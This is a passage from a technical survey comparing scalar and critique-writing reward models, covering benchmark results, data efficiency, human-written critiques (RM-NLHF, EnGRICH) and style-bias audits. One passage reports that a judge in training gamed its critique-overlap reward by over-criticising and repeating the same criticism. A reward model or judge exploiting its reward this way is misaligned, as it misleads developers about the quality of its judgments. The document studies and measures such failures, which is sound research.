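| Slow mode, Qwen3-8B | Reasoning, verdict | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | Reasoning, verdict | 91.0% | 85.0% | – |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B | Reasoning, verdict | 85.2% | 70.2% | – |
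| J1-Llama-8B | Reasoning, verdict | 85.7% | 73.4% | 42.0% |

Wu and colleagues don't list training-set sizes for BR-RM, RM-R1 and J1, the three other judges that reason first. They say they chose 20,000 pairs to match the scale of other methods. They also give Skywork's total as 20 million annotations, but the figure in Skywork's own paper is 26 million pairs.

On Qwen3-8B, slow mode averages 84.2% over the three benchmarks and the scalar model averages 83.2%. Skywork used 1,300 times as many pairs, so the reduction in data seems far larger than the forty to one that Ye and colleagues estimated.

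But the ratio assumes that the scalar model needed all 26 million pairs. In Skywork's experiments, 290,000 pairs from an early version of the dataset were enough for an 8B model to beat the best earlier open scalar model, which had 70 billion parameters. The remaining millions raised the score further, but with diminishing returns. No one has trained a Skywork-style model on carefully chosen sets of 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 pairs to find how many it needs to match slow mode. Qwen3-8B had also learned to reason before it saw any of the 20,000 pairs, and slow mode depends on that earlier training much more than a scalar model does.

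The choice of base model matters more than the choice of design. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, Skywork's Llama model beats its Qwen3 model by 10.2 points on RM-Bench and 6.6 on JudgeBench. The Llama model averages 89.7% over the three benchmarks, more than any model in Wu and colleagues' comparison, which doesn't include it. J1, also built on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, scores about 11 to 38 points lower than Skywork's. A reader could conclude from the first and last rows of the table that critiques are useless, or from the Qwen3 rows that they replace millions of labels.

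Wu and colleagues also scored slow mode more leniently on JudgeBench than the benchmark usually scores judges that compare two answers. Such a judge normally has to be right in both orders to get credit for a pair, but they counted each of the 700 judgments of the 350 pairs separately. The 72.4% accuracy therefore means that slow mode was right in both orders on somewhere between 45% and 72% of pairs, whereas the order of the answers can't affect the scalar model's result.

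The comparison provides even less evidence about generalisation. Skywork's data come from more than 40 collections and cover most kinds of prompt in the benchmarks. The remaining test questions are still familiar in kind after overlapping prompts are removed, so we can't measure how much performance drops on unfamiliar ones.

What more data and written reasoning each add is easier to see within JudgeBench, where all three of these models start from Qwen3-8B:

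| JudgeBench category | Fast mode, 20,000 pairs | Scalar model, 26 million pairs | Slow mode, 20,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 62.6% | 70.1% | 61.9% |
| Reasoning | 58.6% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Mathematics | 78.4% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Coding | 67.9% | 73.8% | 81.0% |

More data is associated with improvements in every category, including knowledge. Reasoning before the verdict adds 19 points on reasoning and 13 on coding but nothing on knowledge, where writing more can't supply a fact the model never learned. We would expect this pattern if the gain came from extra computation.

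The comparison between fast and slow mode also comes close to the control that was missing for CLoud, Critic-RM and DeepSeek-GRM. Both modes use the same base, pairs and pairwise format, and fast mode keeps the text layer. Written reasoning raises the average over the three benchmarks from 77.6% to 84.2%. On RM-Bench it adds 13.7 points in mathematics and 10.9 in code, but only 1.2 in chat and 1.4 in safety. The control is imperfect because slow mode had 400 extra steps of reinforcement learning on its reasoning. Fast mode's accuracy hardly changed during those steps, so the training didn't make the model a better judge in general, but extra training aimed at fast verdicts might have narrowed the gap.

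### Are scalar models data-hungry?

Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) argue in *PaTaRM* that scalar models are "highly data-hungry" and need far more data than critique-based ones. They trained a scalar model based on Qwen3-8B on a subset of the data used for Skywork's first generation of reward models. It scored 86.3% on RewardBench, while Skywork's older model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 92.5%. Because Qwen3 is the stronger base, they attribute the difference to the amount of data.

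Comparing two models with different bases and different data isn't enough to support that conclusion. The dataset released with Skywork's first generation has only 80,000 pairs, which is not a massive corpus. Jian and colleagues mark the Skywork score as possibly contaminated. To show that one kind of model needs more data than the other, they would need results for both kinds trained on increasing amounts of the same data.

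Their own reward model, PaTaRM, makes a better test. It scores one answer at a time, like a scalar model, but writes criteria for the prompt and an assessment before the score. In training, PaTaRM writes several assessments of each answer in a pair. An assessment of the better answer earns a reward if its score is above the worse answer's average, and the other way round for the worse answer. Jian and colleagues trained scalar models on the same pairs:

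| Model | RewardBench, 8B | RM-Bench, 8B | RewardBench, 14B | RM-Bench, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3 as judge | 78.1% | 71.0% | 81.9% | 73.2% |
| Scalar model | 86.3% | 70.3% | 89.9% | 70.9% |
| PaTaRM | 84.3% | 78.7% | 87.2% | 80.3% |

With equal data, the scalar model scores higher on RewardBench at both sizes. Jian and colleagues used that benchmark when they concluded that scalar models need a lot of data. On RM-Bench, the scalar model scores 8.4 and 9.4 points lower, and does slightly worse than the same language model before any reward training.

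This is better evidence about generalisation than about data efficiency. Between the two benchmarks, the 8B scalar model loses 16.0 points and PaTaRM only 5.6. The untrained judge loses 7.1, so the benchmarks' difference in difficulty doesn't explain the scalar model's drop. Skywork's later Llama model loses only 3.6 points, which suggests that better data can prevent such a drop. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the written assessment, because there is no verdict-only version.

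A test with wrong labels suggests that what the language model already knows is important. When Jian and colleagues flipped half of the labels at random, the scalar model fell to chance, while PaTaRM's accuracy dropped and then recovered. Labels that are wrong half the time carry no information about which answer is better, so PaTaRM's remaining accuracy can't have come from them. Jian and colleagues credit part of it to an earlier stage of supervised training. Keeping an ability despite bad labels is useful, but it doesn't show that PaTaRM learns more from each good label.

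In best-of-8 selection, PaTaRM's advantage over the scalar model depends on which model wrote the answers. With answers from GPT-4o-mini, the 8B versions of both reach a win rate of about 59.9% on AlpacaEval. With answers from the weaker Qwen3-4B, PaTaRM reaches 20.0% and the scalar model 14.7%, which is close to the 14.2% from choosing at random.

### A written principle instead of a critique

A critique has to settle what matters for a prompt and then work out whether the answer meets that standard. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, put the first part into the reward model's input. Their model, built at NVIDIA on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, gets a prompt, an answer and a short principle such as "accuracy of information". It answers "Yes" or "No" with a single token, and the reward is

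reward = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

For the sunlight answer with the wrong speed of light, the reward for accuracy is −2.2 if the model gives "No" a probability of 0.9 and "Yes" 0.1. The same answer could get a high reward for a principle like "conciseness".

The principles come from comments that people wrote about individual answers in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset. DeepSeek-V3 turned the comments into principles, each with a yes-or-no label, and had to quote the words that supported each one. The researchers kept only principles that were worded similarly across all the annotators of an answer. About 33,000 of the initial 1.2 million remained, with 1,414 distinct wordings. Three volunteers checked 126 examples, and the majority agreed with the extracted principle and its label 88.9% of the time.

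Wang and colleagues also used these data to train a generative model that reasons before it answers yes or no. The Bradley-Terry baseline learned from preferences on the same prompts and answers, without principles.

| Test | Bradley-Terry model | One-token model with principle | Reasoning model with principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 73.6% | 85.3% | 80.4% |
| RM-Bench, safety | 91.4% | 96.9% | 95.5% |
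| RM-Bench, mathematics | 82.7% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| RM-Bench, code | 66.1% | 70.4% | 77.0% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 78.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| JudgeBench, overall | 68.9% | 76.3% | 81.4% |
| PrincipleBench, overall | 89.5% | 91.6% | 83.8% |
| Time per task | under 0.1 seconds | under 0.1 seconds | over 10 seconds |

The principle helps the one-token model most in chat and safety, where the main difficulty is knowing what to look for, and doesn't help in mathematics. Reasoning adds ten points in mathematics and almost seven in code, but it makes chat and safety worse and takes more than a hundred times as long. Part of the difference may come from the base models, because the reasoning model starts from Qwen3-32B, which is smaller than the one-token model's Llama-3.3-70B but already trained to reason. Even so, the same split between subjects appears when fast and slow modes are compared on a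 single base model.

Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs, to test qualities such as clarity, relevance and lack of repetition. The reasoning model scores lower on it than all four single-pass models in the paper. They suspect that training on mathematics and code leads reasoning models to focus on correctness, whatever principle they are given.

The one-token model's lead over the Bradley-Terry model comes partly from the principles supplied at test time. For each benchmark category, the researchers chose the principle that best described it, which indicated what kind of difference to expect. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the score fell to 81.9% on RM-Bench and 70.9% on JudgeBench, and the lead on JudgeBench shrank from 7.4 points to 2.0. This drop is surprising because every JudgeBench label is about correctness, and it suggests that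 the principle's exact wording matters a good deal. A yes-or-no model trained and tested only on "helpfulness" scored 79.9% on RM-Bench, 1.4 points above the Bradley-Terry model, so the output format explains little of the gain.

To score open-ended conversations, a developer would need a person or another language model to choose a principle for every prompt. This takes much less work than critiquing every answer, because all the answers to a prompt can share one principle.

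The reasoning model scored 81.4% on JudgeBench and ranked first on the leaderboard on 24 September 2025, half a point above the previous leader. Skywork reports 83.4% for an experimental version of its 8B scalar model, which also trained on the rejected pairs with their labels reversed. On these figures, the leading generative and scalar reward models perform about equally well, even on a test of hard reasoning.

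### Reasoning only when the first verdict is uncertain

If reasoning mostly helps on particular kinds of questions, a reward model could save computation by reasoning only on those. Wu and colleagues combine their two modes this way. The model always gives a fast verdict first, and whether it then reasons depends on two measures.

The first measure is the gap between the probabilities of "A" and "B". The second measures how little probability the model gives to any other token. It is the average −log probability of the twenty most likely tokens apart from "A" and "B", so a lower value means that more probability goes to irrelevant tokens. The model starts reasoning only if both measures fall below their thresholds, which are the average values on training pairs that fast mode judged correctly. For the 8B model, the thresholds are 0.642 and 15.1. If the probabilities are 0.75 for "A" and 0.24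 for "B", the gap is 0.51, which is below its threshold. The model would then reason if the second measure were 14, but would output "A" immediately if it were 16.

The system switches modes by adding the word "tie" to the input. Everything before that word stays the same, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the prompt and answers.

| Qwen3-8B | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
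| Always fast | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% | 77.6% |
| Always slow | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% | 84.2% |
| Hybrid | 92.0% | 87.9% | 73.0% | 84.3% |
| Tokens saved by hybrid | 39.1% | 22.3% | 6.2% | 22.5% |

The hybrid is as accurate as always reasoning and takes 27% less time on average. It saves little time on JudgeBench because it uses reasoning on nine out of ten of those questions. A verdict takes 27 seconds with reasoning and 0.12 seconds without, and the hybrid uses reasoning about 61% of the time across all three benchmarks, so it is still far slower than a scalar model.

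Using only the gap between "A" and "B" may be a better trade-off. With this simpler rule, the 8B model used 41% fewer tokens on average than when it always reasoned, and its accuracy was 0.14 points lower. Adding the second measure gives up almost half of the possible token savings for a negligible gain in accuracy.

The model can also be confidently wrong. Wu and colleagues count 1,523 fast errors that slow mode would have corrected, and report that the hybrid sent all but 64 of them to slow mode. But their breakdown by benchmark implies 1,803 such errors, which would lower the share sent to slow mode from 96% to 81%.

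Reasoning also introduces mistakes. On JudgeBench, slow mode corrects a wrong fast verdict in 25.7% of cases and overturns a correct one in 18.1%. Always choosing the correct verdict when the two modes disagree would raise the score to 90.3%. Much of that improvement is probably unachievable, because at least one of two judges guessing independently would be right 75% of the time.

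## Human-written critiques as training data: RM-NLHF and EnGRICH

DeepSeek-GRM and many other judges that reason before their verdict learn only from whether the verdict was right. In the earlier sunlight pair, answer B gives a speed of light ten times too low. One judge might pick A because "B's speed of light is wrong, so its reason doesn't support eight minutes", and another because "A is better organised and easier to follow". The second critique is false, because the two answers differ only in one number. Outcome-only training rewards both judgments equally, and a filter that checks verdicts against labels keeps both.

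Because there are only two possible verdicts, a judge will often reach the right one for the wrong reason. This seldom happens in mathematics, where a wrong argument rarely produces the right number. Suppose a judge finds the real reason on 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It gets 80% of the verdicts right, and a quarter of those are lucky guesses.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) measured how often a judge's critique fails to match a human's even when its verdict is right. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare judges' critiques with ones that people had written about the same pairs. Among right verdicts, the critiques didn't match in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a seven-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. In one example, a judge called two answers about the French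 Revolution factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The human critic also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors.

Applying the guessing arithmetic to these judges' accuracy on the same dataset gives similar numbers, with 22%, 24% and 54% of right verdicts expected to be lucky guesses. But a critique can differ from the human one and still be right. For example, a person may reject an answer for a false date, while a judge rejects it for ignoring half the question.

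### The human comments

The human critiques come from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 pairs of answers to general, scientific, programming and multilingual prompts. Three to five people judged each pair and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. They needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and work experience in software to judge code. They could search the internet but not use language models.

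The NVIDIA group kept the three judgments of each pair that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if even these differed too much. The remaining comments therefore come from pairs on which people mostly agree, so a method that relies on them gets little training on contested pairs.

These comments show what decided each choice, so they add information missing from critiques that a language model writes from the prompt and answers alone.

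### How RM-NLHF rewards a critique

RM-NLHF, the Alibaba group's method, adds a bonus to outcome-only training. For each pair, the judge being trained writes eight judgments. GPT-5 mini compares each critique with the human one, lists the decisive arguments in both and counts the matches. An argument matches only if it makes the same point about the same answer. If the human critique names a fatal error, that error is the only human argument that counts. The overlap score is

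F1 = 2 × matches / (arguments in the judge's critique + arguments in the human critique)

On the sunlight pair, the human critique has one decisive argument, the wrong speed. A judge that names this error and makes one other argument scores 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. If it makes two other arguments, it scores 2 / (3 + 1) = 0.5. The reward is then:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
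- 1 if the verdict is right and F1 is at most 0.5
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and F1 is above 0.5

λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The judge with two extra arguments gets no bonus, so padding a critique doesn't pay. The bonus also lets the judge learn from pairs where all eight verdicts are right, because it still separates the better critiques from the worse ones.

The judge still learned to exploit its reward. When Wang and colleagues used recall as the reward, meaning the share of human arguments that the judge finds, the judge produced too many criticisms. With F1 and long training, it learned to repeat the same criticism, so they now instruct GPT-5 mini to score repetition as zero.

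To check the scoring, the researchers labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 mini's F1 scores matched 42 of their labels. When GPT-5 mini judged the critiques without seeing the human-written ones, it matched only 24, about the same as chance. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the human critiques make the scoring much more accurate.

Most preference datasets have no human critiques. For answer pairs without them, the researchers trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two answers and the judge's critique. MetaRM is a scalar model that starts from the same language model as the judge. If λ is 0.5 and MetaRM predicts 1.3 for a judgment with the right verdict, the judgment gets a reward of 1.3. If MetaRM predicts 0.8, the reward is 1, the minimum for a right verdict.

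MetaRM must be updated throughout training because the judge's critiques keep changing. At every step, it first trains on new critiques of the pairs that have human comments, then scores the critiques of the other pairs. In a test on HelpSteer3, the researchers used human critiques for only half the pairs. With MetaRM scoring the other half, the judge did about as well as with all the human critiques. Without MetaRM, giving the bonus to one half and outcome-only rewards to the other worked worse than using no human critiques.

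### What the human critiques added

For the main experiment, the researchers used 164,062 pairs, of which 36,255 had human critiques. They compared RM-NLHF with RM-R1 and RRM, two outcome-only judges built on the same base models, and with existing scalar models. Three of the seven reported benchmarks test writing. The others are HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and two sets of human preferences on mixed tasks.

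| Average over seven benchmarks | 7–8 billion parameters | 32 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model as judge | 52.1% | 66.7% | – |
| RM-R1, outcome-only | 57.6% | 70.4% | – |
| RRM, outcome-only | 58.9% | 70.1% | – |
| Outcome-only, on RM-NLHF's pairs | 61.6% | – | – |
| RM-NLHF | 63.4% | 73.0% | – |
| Best scalar model of that size | 68.7% | – | 71.8% |

The published average for the smaller RM-NLHF model is 64.8%, but it leaves out one benchmark that the other averages include. The average over all seven benchmarks is 63.4%.

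The smaller RM-NLHF leads RM-R1 by 5.8 points, but most of that lead does not come from human critiques. An outcome-only judge with the same training pairs and settings scores 61.6%. Rewarding good critiques adds 1.9 points, or 3.2 by the published averages. It improves accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by 3.2 points on RewardBench 2 but only 0.4 on LitBench, a creative-writing test. No such control exists at 32 billion parameters, so the human critiques' share of the larger model's lead is unknown.

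### Do generative models gain more from size?

At 7 or 8 billion parameters, all three scalar models in the comparison beat RM-NLHF. Wang and colleagues observe that the generative models improve a lot from 7 to 32 billion parameters, while the scalar models improve only slightly up to 70 billion. They conclude that generative models benefit more from size.

The models differ too much to support this conclusion. The generative judges at both sizes start from Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to reason, while the scalar models start from Llama models. The best small scalar model and the 70-billion-parameter one also come from different developers, who used different training data, and this could account for part of the 3.2-point difference in their scores.

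A simpler explanation is that the smaller base model is an especially weak judge, and reward training makes up some of the difference. Before reward training, the base models improve as judges by 14.6 points from 7 to 32 billion parameters, while RM-NLHF improves by only 9.5. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained in the same way scores 57.6% before reward training, 5.5 points above the smaller Qwen model.

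To compare the effect of size, researchers would have to train scalar and generative models on both Qwen bases with the same 164,062 pairs. They would also have to keep data quality equal, since Skywork's scalar models improved a lot through better data alone.

### EnGRICH: from comments to checklists

*EnGRICH*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, criticises RM-NLHF for reducing each human critique to a number. Its method turns critiques into rubrics, short checklists of what a good critique of a particular pair should cover. For the sunlight pair, a rubric might have the single point "Answer B gives the wrong speed of light".

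The training set has 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 come from HelpSteer3 with human comments. Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model, converts the comments into rubrics. A rubric generator learns to write similar ones from the prompt and answers alone. A verifier learns to check whether a critique covers each point correctly, leaves it out or contradicts it. With m points covered, u missing and e contradicted, the critique's score is

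q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a critique covers two points, misses one and contradicts one, q is 4 / 7 = 0.57. If it had left out the contradicted point, q would be 4 / 6 = 0.67, so contradicting a point lowers q more than omitting it. But false statements about anything outside the rubric don't lower q, whereas each extra argument lowers RM-NLHF's F1.

A judgment earns 1 + 0.5q if its verdict is right and 0 if its verdict is wrong. When all eight judgments of a pair are wrong, the researchers show the judge one of its critiques along with the rubric and the verifier's marks, but not the right verdict, and ask it to try again. If the new verdict is right, the revised judgment replaces the old one, so the judge can still learn from the pair.

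The rubric generator also continues to train, and gets a higher reward when its rubrics rank the judge's critiques that led to right verdicts above those that led to wrong ones. On pairs with human comments, the rubric derived from those comments is also used to rank critiques that share the same outcome. After training, the judge works without the rubric generator or the verifier.

### Results against matched baselines

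The researchers trained every method on the same two base models. They also reran RM-NLHF and tested RC-GRPO, which rewards agreement with human reasons but can train only on the 12,000 pairs that include those reasons.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Outcome-only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RC-GRPO | 65.9% | 66.6% |
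| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH, rubric generator frozen early | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

These are averages over seven benchmarks, most of them also used in the RM-NLHF paper. EnGRICH beats outcome-only training by about three points on both base models. RM-NLHF gains 0.3 points on one and loses 0.2 on the other, so the 1.9-point gain in its own paper did not replicate. The EnGRICH group had an interest in beating RM-NLHF, and it used different base models and fewer pairs, but I would still treat RM-NLHF's effect on verdict accuracy as unconfirmed.

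The most informative row is the one with the frozen rubric generator, which learned from rubrics based on human comments but stopped learning once the judge's training began. With the generator frozen, most of EnGRICH's advantage disappears, and the Gemma judge does slightly worse than with outcome-only training. Human comments alone therefore don't explain the gain, which depends on training the generator further. Four-fifths of the pairs used for that training have only ordinary preference labels.

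The gain may also come from Qwen3.7-Max, which is given the pairs as well as the human comments and also generates the verifier's training labels. A useful control would have it write rubrics for the same 12,000 pairs without the comments. If those rubrics worked equally well, the benefit would come from the stronger model, as in the distillation objection to synthetic critiques.

EnGRICH's gains extend beyond data like its human comments. On Qwen3-4B, it beats outcome-only training by 1.9 points on HelpSteer3, but by 6.4 on HREF (a test of instruction following) and 5.1 on a writing benchmark. This is encouraging evidence that training on one dataset of comments can help with other tasks. It is little help in judging whether critique-based models generalise better than scalar ones, because neither paper trained a scalar model on the same pairs.

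### Measuring the critiques

*EnGRICH* also evaluates critiques by their overlap with human reasons. GPT-5.5 turns the human feedback on a pair into a reference list of three to seven points and splits the judge's critique into separate claims. It then scores how closely each claim matches each reference point, from 0 to 1. A program pairs them off so that the total, M, is as large as possible and no claim or point counts twice. With a claims and h reference points,

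F1 = 2M / (a + h)

If a judge makes five claims, the reference has four points, and three match fully, then three-fifths of the judge's claims are in the reference and the judge found three-quarters of the reference points. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two shares, 6 / 9 = 0.67, which is closer to the smaller share.

The researchers average this score over pairs where every judge reached the right verdict, so a judge can't score higher just by picking the right answer more often. They also measure the share of a judge's right verdicts whose critique has an F1 of at most 0.5 on decisive arguments, as in RM-NLHF.

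| EnGRICH on Qwen3-4B | HelpSteer3 accuracy | Overlap with human reasons | Right verdicts with a poor critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77.1% | 18.2% | 28.1% |
| Rubric generator frozen early | 77.1% | 15.7% | 33.9% |
| No reward for good critiques | 76.0% | 14.5% | 34.2% |

The top two rows have the same verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3, but their critiques differ, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would see no reason to prefer one judge over the other. This matters for the claim that critiques give richer feedback, because a judge with accurate verdicts can still give the wrong reasons to a person, or to a policy that reads its critiques.

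The absolute scores are also low. For a critique with five claims and a reference with four points, an F1 of 18.2% corresponds to M = 0.82, less than one full match. Some of the unmatched claims may be valid points that no annotator mentioned in a comment of at most 50 words. The score measures agreement with particular people, which is only part of a critique's quality.

GPT-5.5 makes the reference lists and does the scoring for both measures. Its input for each list includes the two answers as well as the human feedback, so some "human" points may come from GPT-5.5 instead. Any bias it has toward certain kinds of argument can affect both the references and the matches. The RM-NLHF paper's small check tested a different model, GPT-5 mini, and a different way of matching. Having people rate a sample of critiques without knowing which judge wrote them would give better evidence.

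Wang and colleagues tested the critiques without relying on the reference lists by having Gemini 2.5 Pro improve answers using only the critiques. RM-NLHF selected two answers to each problem, and both RM-NLHF and the outcome-only judge critiqued them. After editing, 87.2% of the programs on HumanEval+ were correct with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% with the outcome-only judge's, a difference of eight problems out of 164. In mathematics the difference was 1.4 points. This is the best evidence in either paper that training on human reasons makes critiques more useful, though the effect is small outside code.

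EnGRICH also outperformed the other judges in an editing test. But each judge critiqued two answers it had picked itself from a set of eight, so the result reflects both how well it selected answers and how well it critiqued them.

### What does a human critique cost?

Both papers call human critiques expensive, but neither gives a price or an annotation time. The added cost can be roughly estimated from the length of the texts. In HelpSteer3, a conversation and its two answers average about 6,000 characters, or 1,000 words. An annotator who reads 240 words a minute needs about four minutes to read them before choosing an answer. Writing a 30-word reason at 30 words a minute adds one minute. On these assumptions, a short critique raises the cost of a label by about a quarter, or by less if the annotator also has to check facts.

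Longer critiques, such as those in *HelpSteer3*, would more than double the time spent on a pair. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected separate feedback of 50 to 250 words on each answer, and the texts they kept average 438 characters. For two answers, that is about 150 words, or five minutes of writing.

It is also uncertain how many human critiques are needed. EnGRICH compares versions trained with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 human-critiqued pairs, all with the same 60,000 preference labels. Verdict accuracy and critique quality both rose with the number of critiques, and the version with 3,000 already did better than the one with none. But the version with none also lacked the initial training on Qwen3.7-Max's rubrics, which could also explain the improvement over it. Each pair had at least three annotators, so 12,000 pairs represent at least 36,000 human judgments.

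Using the critiques costs money too. With the batch size and number of steps in the RM-NLHF paper, GPT-5 mini has to compare about 540,000 critiques with human ones during training. Scoring critiques also makes each training step 26% longer for the smaller model and 17% longer for the larger one, even when much of the scoring runs in parallel with other work.

If a short comment adds only a quarter to the cost of a preference label, 12,000 comments cost as much as 3,000 extra labels. Adding those labels to a set of 60,000 would probably improve accuracy very little, so EnGRICH's three-point gain would be good value. Neither paper trains an outcome-only judge on the extra labels that the same money would buy, and that experiment would also have to account for Qwen3.7-Max's contribution.

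## Tests for length, style and order bias in both kinds of model

A reward model is biased if its score or verdict changes with a feature that should not matter. Common examples are an answer's length, formatting, confident tone or position in the prompt, or whether a related model wrote it. The claim that critiques reduce bias rests on the idea that a judge that gives the same reasons a person would give ought to be harder to sway by the look of an answer.

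Answer B from the sunlight pair could gain headings, bullet points and three more paragraphs and still have the wrong speed of light. A critique could help because writing "at this speed the trip would take 83 minutes" puts the error into the text on which the verdict depends. But a critic biased towards headings may praise them instead. The model may also lean towards B before it writes the critique, which then only rationalises a verdict the model was already likely to give.

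### RM-Bench's hard case

*RM-Bench* tests for style bias by presenting right and wrong answers in each of three styles. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, so a reward model can't use authorship to pick the better one. For chat questions, the researchers had GPT-4o put factual errors into good answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled several solutions and kept one right and one wrong. GPT-4o then made two more versions of each answer, one without Markdown formatting and one a concise summary.

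In one example about Schrödinger's cat, the scalar model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence stating that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to an incorrect version with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the incorrect version raised its score to 4.66.

A comparison counts as hard when the wrong answer is more elaborate, easy when the right answer is, and normal when both have the same style. In chat, for example, concise right answers average 40 tokens, while formatted wrong answers average 489.

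The gap between a judge's accuracy on easy and hard comparisons measures style bias better than hard accuracy alone, which also rises when the judge gets better at finding errors. A judge that always chose the more elaborate answer would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong, while a judge indifferent to style would do equally well on both. The results below come from *RM-Bench* and from Wu and colleagues.

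| Model | Type | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 91.8% | 76.1% | 44.8% | 47.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | Scalar | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Scalar | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Critique-based | 84.6% | 76.5% | 57.0% | 27.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B | Critique-based | 79.2% | 71.7% | 59.7% | 19.5 |
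| RRM-32B | Critique-based | 90.7% | 85.3% | 76.3% | 14.4 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | Critique-based | 91.7% | 87.3% | 76.1% | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, fast mode | Verdict-only | 79.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, slow mode | Critique-based | 89.5% | 87.8% | 87.4% | 2.1 |

The scalar models of 2024 had a severe style bias. Skywork's model did worse than guessing on hard comparisons, getting 28.4% right in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Most of the critique-based models in the table have smaller gaps, but they are newer and often larger.

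The judges in the last two rows share a base model and training pairs, and their results don't support the claim that written reasoning reduces style bias. Fast mode has almost no gap between easy and hard comparisons. Reasoning adds 5.9 points on hard comparisons but 10.1 on easy ones, so it makes the judge more accurate without making it less sensitive to style. It isn't clear why fast mode's gap is so small. Judging both answers together can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-GRM also does this and has a gap of 27.6 points. Testing a scalar model trained from the same base on the same 20,000 pairs would help narrow down the cause.

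Wu and colleagues describe scalar and generative models as complementary, because scalar models do best on easy comparisons and generative ones on hard ones. However, a style bias would also produce high accuracy on easy comparisons, where the more elaborate answer is the right one. SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model tested as a reward model, seems to have the opposite bias, towards plain answers, since it gets 69.4% of hard comparisons right and only 57.5% of easy ones.

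The scalar models in the table are old, and no easy and hard results are listed for their successors. However, the overall RM-Bench score is the plain average of the three levels, so it sets a lower limit on hard accuracy. Skywork-Reward-V2's Llama model scores 92.8% overall. If it got every easy and normal comparison right, its hard accuracy would be 3 × 92.8 − 200 = 78.4%, so its actual hard accuracy is at least that high. This is higher than the hard accuracy of RRM-32B and BR-RM-Qwen-8B, so a scalar model can overcome most of this bias through better preference data. The same calculation for Skywork's Qwen3-8B model gives a limit of only 47.8%, which is too low to be informative.

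### Reward Auditor: shifts that don't change the winner

A cue can change a reward model's scores without changing which answer scores higher. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models for such shifts by making ten kinds of change to RM-Bench's pairs. Five affect the prompt: emphasis marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, and typing errors. The other five affect the answers: synonyms for key words, added length, Markdown structure, translation into another language, and translation combined with added length and structure.

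The test measures how much a change lowers the reward model's confidence in the better answer, which is the Bradley-Terry probability computed from the two scores. If a change narrows the gap between the scores from 0.8 to 0.3, confidence falls from 0.69 to 0.57. The researchers calculate this drop for every pair, then divide the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size. An average drop of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.20 gives an effect size of 0.25.

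They use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the drop. If the change had no systematic effect, each drop could just as well have been a rise of the same size, so they flip the signs of the drops at random many times and count how often the result is at least as large as the real one. If this happens in 4 of 999 rounds, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. They also correct for running ten tests on each model, which would otherwise produce false alarms.

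On the chat questions, 22 of the 26 models have at least one statistically significant drop. Averaging the published effect sizes by type of model gives the following picture:

| Change | 21 scalar models | 3 generative models |
|---|---|---|
| Web link added to the prompt | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Answers translated | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Answers lengthened | −0.02 | 0.10 |
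| Answers given Markdown structure | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The scalar models lose more confidence when the wording or language changes, and the generative ones lose more when the answers become longer or more structured. For example, the confidence of Skywork-Reward-V2's Llama model in the right answer falls with synonyms (a drop of 0.45) and translation (0.55), but rises with length and structure (−0.38 and −0.49). The data that helped it on RM-Bench's hard case did not make it robust to changes in wording. The audit also includes two models trained by direct preference optimisation, a method that derives a score from the policy's own answer probabilities. One, SOLAR, has the largest drops of all for length and structure (0.77 and 0.91), while the other has no significant drop.

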